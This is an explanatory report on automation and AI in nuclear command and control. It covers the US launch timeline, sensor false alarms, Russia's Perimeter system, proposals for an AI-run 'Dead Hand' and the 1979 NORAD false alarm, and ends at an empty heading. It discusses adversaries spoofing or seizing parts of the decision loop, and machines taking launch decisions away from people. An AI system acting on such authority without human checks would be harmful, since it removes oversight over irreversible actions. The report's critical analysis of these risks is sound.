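# The risk of hostile takeover and false alarm in automated nuclear decision systems

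## How does a missile warning become an order to launch?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to control nuclear forces. US NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The decision loop is the chain within NC3 that leads from a sensor reading to assessment, advice, decision, order and launch. Computers already move and sort much of the data along this chain, and governments replacing old equipment must decide how much more of the work to automate.

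That decision raises two fears. The first is that an adversary could deceive the system or seize part of it, causing a launch that no leader wanted or blocking one that a leader ordered. The second is that a sensor could register solar glare as a rocket, or a circuit could fail, and nobody would catch the error because fewer people stand between it and the weapons. How seriously to take either fear depends on at which points people are involved, how many minutes they have and what they can check. The American process is the best documented, but its operating procedures remain secret, and the public record consists of official summaries, a Senate inquiry, a redacted military instruction and reconstructions by outside experts.

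### From a heat signal to the launch crews

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to take nuclear forces off high alert, wrote it as an unofficial scenario of a Russian missile attack. The timetable involves NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces and advises the president on how to use them.

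| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect hot exhaust and send the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options |
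| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock their missiles, and send the launch signals |
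| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

The first minute is mostly automated. Satellites detect the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor, and the system compares it with signatures from earlier launches. After a run of false alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that many other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat similar to a rocket motor's. A detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will therefore also report many things that are not launches. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about readings and sensor adjustments that involved no threat, and another 78 about detections that might have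 been threats to North America.

Crews are responsible for sorting those readings. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, since released with redactions and perhaps superseded, that divides the job into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora. In discrimination, crews and computers work out whether the event threatens the United States or its allies. Notification passes the result to the command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

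Commanders then confer, and in 1980 they had three levels of conference. Duty officers at the main command posts held a missile display conference to judge the raw data. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 and found that no missile attack conference had ever been held. The 2011 instruction mentions a "National Event" and a "National Threat" conference, apparently the successors.

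Once the warning reaches the president, he or she can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority. An aide carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans, and the president carries a card, the "biscuit", with the identifying codes. Up to a dozen or so senior advisers and commanders may join the call. In Blair's account, they stay silent unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises and real events some have failed to join in time.

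After that point, the Pentagon's officers confirm that the voice on the line is the president's, and the launch crews confirm that the order, which is about half the length of a tweet, carries the right codes. None of them is responsible for checking whether the attack is real. Officers may question whether an order is legal, but the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and changes in the order more often than to refusal. Errors can also arise at this stage. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

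### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

US warning crews rely on what the military calls dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service defines it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and radar detects echoes from solid objects, so whatever causes a false reading in one will seldom cause a matching false reading in the other. Sunlight on a cloud returns no missile-like radar track, and a spent rocket body has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In October 1979, a coastal radar generated a false launch and impact report from such a rocket body as it fell out of orbit.

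Sources differ on how strictly the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, however, officers notify the president on the basis of the satellite data, and the STRATCOM commander has finished a first briefing by about the time the radars can first detect missiles coming from Russia. The two accounts are consistent if "alert" means a confirmed finding of attack. In that case, the second sensor is a check only on the president's decision, since an unconfirmed warning can still reach the president. The confirmation then arrives in the middle of the few minutes set aside for thinking.

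Sensor coverage also has gaps. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes describes, operators rated a sensor system green, the top grade, once it covered 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. Crews could therefore have only one kind of evidence of a launch from the remaining quarter, even when the system was rated green.

### What launch on warning adds

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. These flight times matter mainly because of launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor warnings, before any enemy warhead has exploded. US officials call their version launch under attack. Silos are fixed and Russia knows where they are, so the missiles inside may be destroyed unless they are launched before the warheads arrive.

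Blair's timetable gives the president seven minutes at most to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to launch the missiles from the thirty minutes, which leaves "at best 2-3 minutes". None of these figures is official, and they differ largely because analysts set aside different amounts of time for the other steps. The time from decision to launch is less disputed. A 1975 RAND report, declassified and published by the National Security Archive, put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Blair has the first ones leaving their silos after about five.

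If warheads from a submarine attack land after fifteen minutes, the president in Blair's scenario is still deliberating. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out in 1980 that submarine missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command system early on, so commanders would have full use of it only for a short time. The radars facing the sea would detect such missiles sooner than the northern radars detect ICBMs, the long-range missiles that fly in from another continent. This earlier detection recovers some minutes, but it doesn't reduce the time people spend conferring and deciding.

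Much of this pressure comes from policy. Submarines at sea can survive an attack on the homeland, bombers can take off early, and the president can choose to wait. In 1997 a Clinton administration official said that the United States had the technical capability for launch on warning but did not rely on it. However, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, US forces are still always ready, as they were during the Cold War, to launch promptly on news of an incoming attack if the president orders it.

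Critics of the option to launch on warning point to the false alarms of the Cold War. A president who could not fire within half an hour would have to wait for better information, and a false alarm would become clear when no explosions followed. Lewis notes that once missiles are launched, nobody can countermand the order if the warning proves false. Defenders reply that the option compels nobody to use it, and that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) adds that holding fire could sometimes leave the country in more danger, for example if the attack were about to knock out its forces or its command system. The defenders' claim about ambiguous data is persuasive in a quiet period of peacetime, but it is much weaker when leaders already half expect an attack, which is when a president would consider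 using the option.

### Weapons that must always work and never misfire

These arguments stem from a conflict that no design removes. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, in any conditions, but no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

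Measures that prevent wrongful launches tend to make valid orders harder to carry out, and vice versa. An unlock code stops a rogue crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal crew if an attack has cut the link that would have carried the code. Airborne command posts allow an order to go out after the Pentagon has been destroyed, but each one is another place from which a wrong order could come.

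The sensors involve the same trade-off, and the military balances speed against false reports differently for different weapons. Missiles fired within a region arrive so fast that regional commanders have adopted what they call assured warning, which means they take the quickest possible report and accept more false ones. Warnings of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous. Yet Hayes points out that the two warning networks share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in the common equipment could affect both. The 2011 instruction also required an operator in the regional network to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, to prevent accidental releases, but it allowed the site commander to reduce this to one action in a crisis or war.

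### Which step the machine takes over

Discussions of automation usually classify systems by how much control a person has. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act unless a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene in time. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A supervisor who has four seconds to halt a process is nominally on the loop but effectively out of it, and someone who approves whatever appears on the screen is in the loop only formally.

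In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise covers both the information behind the decision and the launch itself, but it does not specify how much the human must be able to verify. "Automating the loop" can also mean at least four different things.

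- Detection: software decides which readings count as a possible attack. Saltini and colleagues describe alerts that the system generates by itself when data cross preset thresholds. A mistake here produces a false alarm or a missed attack, and several people still have a chance to notice.
- Advice: software merges the data into a picture of the situation, predicts targets and ranks responses. A mistake here is harder to see, because the people who would have to catch it are looking at the picture that contains it.
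- Decision: software chooses whether to fire. This removes the one human check that bears on whether a launch should happen at all.
- Execution: software writes, sends and carries out the order after a human has decided. The danger lies in a garbled, misdirected or forged order, and good judgement at the top offers no protection against that.

Saltini and colleagues report that the US system partly automates detection, advice and execution, but not the launch decision. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's early AI programmes, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that public debate has focused on the wrong problem. He considers handing launch authority to a machine the gravest risk, but one that governments understand well and could prohibit fairly easily. He worries more about false confidence in the information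 that reaches leaders, including information from ordinary military and intelligence systems outside NC3. His argument is persuasive because a president can be in the loop throughout and still order a launch against an attack that is not happening.

### Accident, spoofing and takeover

A wrong launch could begin by accident, when a natural event resembles a missile, a component fails or an operator makes a mistake. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. An adversary could also cause a wrong launch by spoofing, which means feeding the system false signals or data so that it reports something untrue while working as designed. In a takeover, the adversary gains unauthorised access to part of the loop and alters, blocks or issues its messages.

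The two-sensor rule works best against accidental sensor faults, because unrelated faults rarely coincide in time and place. A spoofer can make false signals coincide on purpose, but has to imitate both heat and radar echoes consistently. An intruder inside the network may not need to imitate either, because data from the two kinds of sensor eventually reach the same computers and screens. Anyone who can alter messages beyond that point can bypass the comparison. This is an inference from the published layout, but an accident in June 1980 showed that the layout allows it. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put non-existent missiles on command-post displays although no sensor had detected any. Officers could tell that the warning was false, partly because some sensors also sent their data directly to the command posts by a separate route.

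Takeover also threatens both halves of the always/never requirement, since an intruder who could forge a message might also be able to suppress a real one. Cortino and Murphy warn that hostile use of AI could disrupt either orders or sensor data, but they cite no case in which it has. In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required an independent review of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use.

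### Russia and China

Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast Cold War networks, each linking hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. Russia also has Perimeter, a system built to ensure retaliation if the leadership is destroyed, for which the United States has no acknowledged equivalent. There is little reliable public information about how a warning travels through the Russian system, so Blair's timings for the American one can't be assumed to apply to it.

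China has a simpler system with little Cold War hardware to replace, so it can install modern technology faster. For decades it planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon reported in 2024 and again in 2025 that China was moving towards launch on warning, although as of 2023 most of its strategic forces had not made the change and Chinese strategists were still debating its merits. If China completes the change, its leaders will have as little time to decide as American and Russian leaders do, with a newer warning network and far less experience of its false alarms.

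## How much of this do machines do today, and who wants more?

As Saltini and colleagues report, the United States automates part of every stage except the decision to launch, and most of the projects on public record would extend detection and advice. Only a few writers have proposed automating the decision itself, although the Soviet Union built a system that came close to doing so. Contract notices and the trade press show what the US military wants to buy, and former officials describe what they think it should buy, but very few people outside government know which software runs in the command posts. The lack of a public record of some use of AI is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

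Much of the existing automation is older than modern AI. It follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as preset thresholds for an alert. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, derives its rules from many examples instead. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought of, but people often find it hard to tell why it gave a particular answer.

### Sorting missiles from everything else

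*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the data and judge the threat. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, which are paths a computer pieces together from readings that don't come from a missile. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi says the benefits depend on the software's success, so it should be counted as in development rather than in use.

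Agahi also suggests using AI to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The satellite system already makes a similar comparison, so this would refine an existing step. A newer idea is to have software look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. Whether such tools would reduce false alarms overall depends partly on how much crews come to rely on them.

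The most ambitious current plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces. In September 2026, its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice invited companies to bid to supply software that combines satellite images, radar, live video, map data and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should appear in the results within five seconds, and preferably within two. Each alert should carry a confidence score, and users should be able to see the reasoning and where the data came from. The results would go both to people's screens and directly to other machines, and the alerts should support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows".

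The notice requested bids by 24 September, so there is not yet a product. It covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning. Agahi still treats it as a sign of where early warning is going, which is plausible because regional and nuclear warning share some equipment.

If the software does reach nuclear warning, it could weaken the two-sensor rule. Once it has merged infrared and radar data into a single alert with a single score, an officer may not notice that one of the sensors detected nothing. The requirement to show where data came from would help, provided that somebody has time to look. If analysts already believe that an attack is likely, their intelligence reports could also raise the score of an ambiguous reading when an independent check matters most. Both problems are inferences from the notice, and a careful design could avoid them.

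The plan makes more sense for the job that Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes. In wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran, operators must decide within moments which incoming missiles to target with scarce interceptors. Defence companies are already working with AI firms to help them. Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with Camgian in July 2026, and BAE has one with Scale AI. A false report in that setting usually wastes an interceptor, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a system that warns a president of a nuclear attack.

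### How ordinary military AI could reach the nuclear system

AI could also enter nuclear decision-making through networks that the Pentagon is building for conventional war. Its 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and that AI is central to the second, where it takes in and analyses information to speed up a commander's decisions. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

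A conclusion that AI software produced for a conventional commander could therefore reach a nuclear one, even if nobody decided to put AI into NC3. It is unclear how close this is. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the network and measure progress, which suggests that much of it is unfinished. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* notes that a promise of human control over launches leaves several such routes open.

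Some former officials want AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and technology policy at the State Department and the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits for warning and detection, and would exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. That position has quickly become conventional. When he suggested in 2021 that the United States should promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Pentagon colleagues wondered why anyone would do such a thing.

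Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior arms control official, lists possible uses for AI in the same conversation. It might detect an attack sooner, combine intelligence faster and give the president a few more minutes to decide. During a war it might track which targets other weapons had already destroyed, or advise that some targets didn't matter for the president's political aim. These are ideas rather than programmes, and Vaddi admits that he and many other nuclear specialists are poorly placed to judge what AI can do in their field.

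Automation would probably give the president few extra minutes. By Blair's timings, software that did the warning crews' work instantly would add about three. Saving more time would require shortening the conference that follows, where senior officers first have a chance to object.

Vaddi says that no American nuclear delivery system can choose and strike targets on its own. He can imagine a system thirty years from now in which a president approves an attack option once and weapons already in the region carry out their parts without further approval. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. The United States has long objected to one possible example, Russia's Poseidon, an unmanned underwater nuclear weapon. Yet McGuire also expects that once nuclear weapons are flying, AI will make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use,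 so his firm limit covers only the first decision to use them.

### A low priority, or already under way?

In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in its campaign against Iran. They mentioned one nuclear use that was still progressing, protecting NC3 against cyberattack.

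The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same campaign. It argues that AI is entering nuclear strategy through "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to try to stop enemy missiles before they take off. These operations depend on predicting what an enemy is about to do and finding its launchers, and the military already uses AI for this kind of intelligence work. An AI forecast of an imminent launch could lead the president to strike first, even if no satellite gave a false reading and NC3 had not changed.

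The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Rhombus reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78 per cent) proved accurate. That figure means little without knowing what the predictions were about, since a forecaster can reach 78 per cent by predicting mostly routine events. The company also says it calmed a crisis by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for preparations for nuclear escalation.

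The two accounts are compatible, because Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities and The New Republic describes a possible side effect of them. The magazine shows that the military is buying predictive AI and that its doctrine includes strikes before an enemy launch, but not that an AI prediction has yet influenced a nuclear decision. The danger also depends on how other governments react. Shanahan, whom the magazine quotes, considers the widespread use of AI to find and continuously track other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising. A government that expects to lose its weapons and leaders in the first minutes of a war has a motive to make retaliation automatic.

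China might be such a government, but little is known about its use of AI in nuclear operations. In November 2024 the American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi included the same sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on the issue at the time, calls it a shared statement of intent rather than an agreement, and describes it as simpler and narrower than the American promise. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so China remains free to automate warning and advice. China keeps any such work secret, as the United States does with its own. China's move towards launch on warning gives it a reason to want faster assessment, but is not evidence that it has a programme.

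### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automating retaliation. Its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order a response, and the fear grew as the United States developed submarine-launched missiles accurate enough to destroy command posts from close range. Its retaliation system, Perimeter, often called Dead Hand by Western writers, reportedly entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described how it was supposed to work.

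1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. By most accounts it is normally off.
2. A network of sensors monitors ground shocks, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors register one, the system checks whether its communication links to the General Staff, the military high command, still work.
4. If the links work, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone with authority is still alive.
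5. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
6. Those officers can fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the same outline, and *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) puts three officers in the bunker. Unlike launch on warning, Perimeter reacts to explosions, so sunlight on a cloud or a faulty warning satellite alone could not trigger it. A mistake would require both false signs of a nuclear blast and a loss of contact with Moscow, during a crisis in which someone had already switched the system on.

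Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about whether a person must still act after that. Colonel General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically, even if every commander were dead. Vitaly Katayev, a former adviser to the Communist Party leadership, said in 1993 that the system was operational but not completely automatic. Two others denied that an automatic version had ever entered service. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said designers had completed such a system but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

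Later accounts favour a human role. David Hoffman, a historian of the Soviet weapons programmes, writes that planners drew up a fully automatic design, thought it crazy and chose the version with officers in a bunker. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also says that a person must act. Hoffman's account fits most of the testimony, since some officials may have been describing the rejected design and others the one the Soviet Union built, but it does not explain Korobushin's statement. Blair reported in 1993 that many Russian missiles could fire automatically once the command rockets had sent their signal. If he was right, the officers in the bunker would be the last people able to stop a launch, and they might know little more than the sensor readings and the fact that the telephone lines were dead.

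Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leadership died. Without Perimeter, the leader would face pressure to fire at once. This is the strongest argument for automating any part of the launch process, because the automation gives people more time to decide. The argument holds only if the leader trusts the system enough to wait for the explosions. Perimeter also could not deter an enemy while it was secret, and it became publicly known only in the early 1990s, so its benefit came almost entirely from its effect on Soviet leaders.

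The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. Schwartz and Horowitz classify it as a system of fixed rules, and no public account shows that Russia has added machine learning to it. Russia has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear use, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France.

### The proposal for an American version

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed something similar for the United States in the article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were reducing the time available to respond to an attack. Deterrence would weaken, they reasoned, if an enemy hoped to destroy the American command system before the president could give an order. They recommended "an automated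 strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to make retaliation certain enough that an enemy would not be tempted to attack.

Critics replied mainly that such a system could start a war by accident. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, made this central to his criticism of the proposal, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Schwartz and Horowitz list other objections. Engineers have almost no data from real nuclear wars on which to train the software, and an adversary might hack it. It might also act faster than people could correct it, as automated trading did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market lost around a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be reversed. Nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear operations, see substantial risk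 in removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The case for the proposal depends on whether American retaliation is in doubt. If the submarines and airborne command posts would still work after an attack, automation adds little certainty and a good deal of risk. Danilevich gave a similar reason for the Soviet decision, saying that better early warning and readier missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary. The danger also depends on what would set off the response. Most false alarms would not trigger a system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did. A system that had to act before the warheads landed would rely on warning sensors, and their errors would directly affect the launch decision.

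### Do automated threats work better?

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack, while Schwartz and Horowitz examine whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail. A threat of nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out might be suicidal and everyone expects a leader to back down. A computer could make the threat more believable because it will follow its program however terrible the consequences. The same logic applies in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve because the first no longer can.

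To test this, they asked British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second, the automated system has been switched on.

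The first survey, in September 2023, involved 800 citizens. For the second, in February 2024, the researchers recruited about 1,060 more and removed a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would decide, which made the two versions more alike. Each citizen read one version. The third survey, in October 2024, involved 117 MPs. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

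| Effect of automating the threat | First survey of citizens | Second survey of citizens | Survey of MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would fire if NATO intervened | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for intervening anyway | Significantly lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
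| Belief that Russia might fire by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for a general audience, describes automated threats as both more credible and more effective. Only the first survey supports both claims. The second supports the claim about credibility, and the MPs' answers support the one about effectiveness, which is odd because a threat should work by being believed. The researchers suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

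The effect on MPs was also modest. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people, and an earlier draft from 2025 reports an average shift of 0.18 on a seven-point scale. That draft covers the same three surveys, so it is not independent evidence. Even in the first survey, 42 to 47 per cent of citizens supported intervening under either threat.

The scenario also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality. Respondents learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system existed and was running, whereas a real government would wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a hidden override. The threat is most believable if nobody can switch the system off, but that is also when a false alarm would be most dangerous. A leader who kept an override would be safer but would gain less from the threat.

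Schwartz and Horowitz think that most leaders will refuse to automate nuclear use because of the risks. They think the temptation is greatest for a country that fears a stronger nuclear power could wipe out its leadership, expects a very rapid conventional defeat or is already losing on the battlefield. Crisis games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider offer some support for the first case. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that players who feared their command system was about to collapse often wanted to hand the launch decision to an algorithm. Her games are short and stressful, and the players seldom explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended.

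## What stopped past false alarms from leading to war?

Officers have several times refused to believe the kind of warning data that a launch algorithm would act on. The best-known cases are a simulated attack that reached live American screens in November 1979, a faulty chip in June 1980, sunlight on clouds over American missile fields in September 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. Secret memos to President Carter, a Senate inquiry and audits give an almost minute-by-minute account of the two American cases. The public evidence on the other two is much thinner, mainly interviews with one Soviet officer, a remark by President Boris Yeltsin and what outside experts infer from the design of the satellites.

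### How often the warning system was wrong

In the first half of 1980, American command posts held 2,159 routine missile display conferences, about 600 more than in all of 1979. They also held 69 conferences about possible threats, nearly as many as in all of 1979. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the increase.

The level of a conference mattered because forces reacted to it. Once officers called a threat assessment conference, for example, airborne command posts prepared for take-off. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, without waiting for a conference. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that some nuclear-armed bombers had always been in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. Better early warning had since allowed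 them to stay on the ground, but crews then had to get ready at every warning, however doubtful.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 concerned real objects. One was in October 1979, when a coastal radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). That autumn Odom also argued against the new option to launch under attack. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he called the warning systems "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under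 attack.

In March 1980, Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training, and the area where one might land appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, as Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), and the president's emergency plane started to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Because the missiles were real, a second sensor could not have ended this alarm by detecting nothing.

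Errors in NORAD's own computer and communications equipment caused the other two conferences and produced by far the largest apparent attacks. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because Odom wrote the same day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the alarm had not reached the level of a conference.

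### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

The first of these errors occurred while NORAD was testing new software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. On 9 November 1979, the test data fed into the live warning system for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because the simulation passed from the test computers into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

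The National Security Archive reports that about 1,400 Soviet missiles appeared on the screens. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that they had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture reached four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. Someone relying only on the screen would have had little reason to doubt the warning.

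Officers could check the warning display against data that some sensors sent them directly. Brown's secret report to Carter, part of Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), says this allowed staff at SAC and the Pentagon to notice inconsistencies within sixty seconds. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the data to NORAD's own assessment, so the two figures may cover different intervals.

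By then ten fighters and the president's emergency plane had taken off, the latter without the president. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces reacted as well. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for those forces, and in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), the U.S. Department of State instructed diplomats to tell NATO allies the same. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Geoffrey Forden of MIT, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, makes the narrower claim that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. Brown had good reason to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret, with access to the records, and he admitted the unnecessary take-offs. Forden's account could also be true if the missile crews received a warning but no order to change their readiness.

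Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not known of the warning at the time. Pentagon officials drafted a dismissive reply. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, objected to its tone and asked whether Washington wouldn't worry if the Soviets had a similar false alarm. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he added that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

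### June 1980: random numbers from a faulty chip

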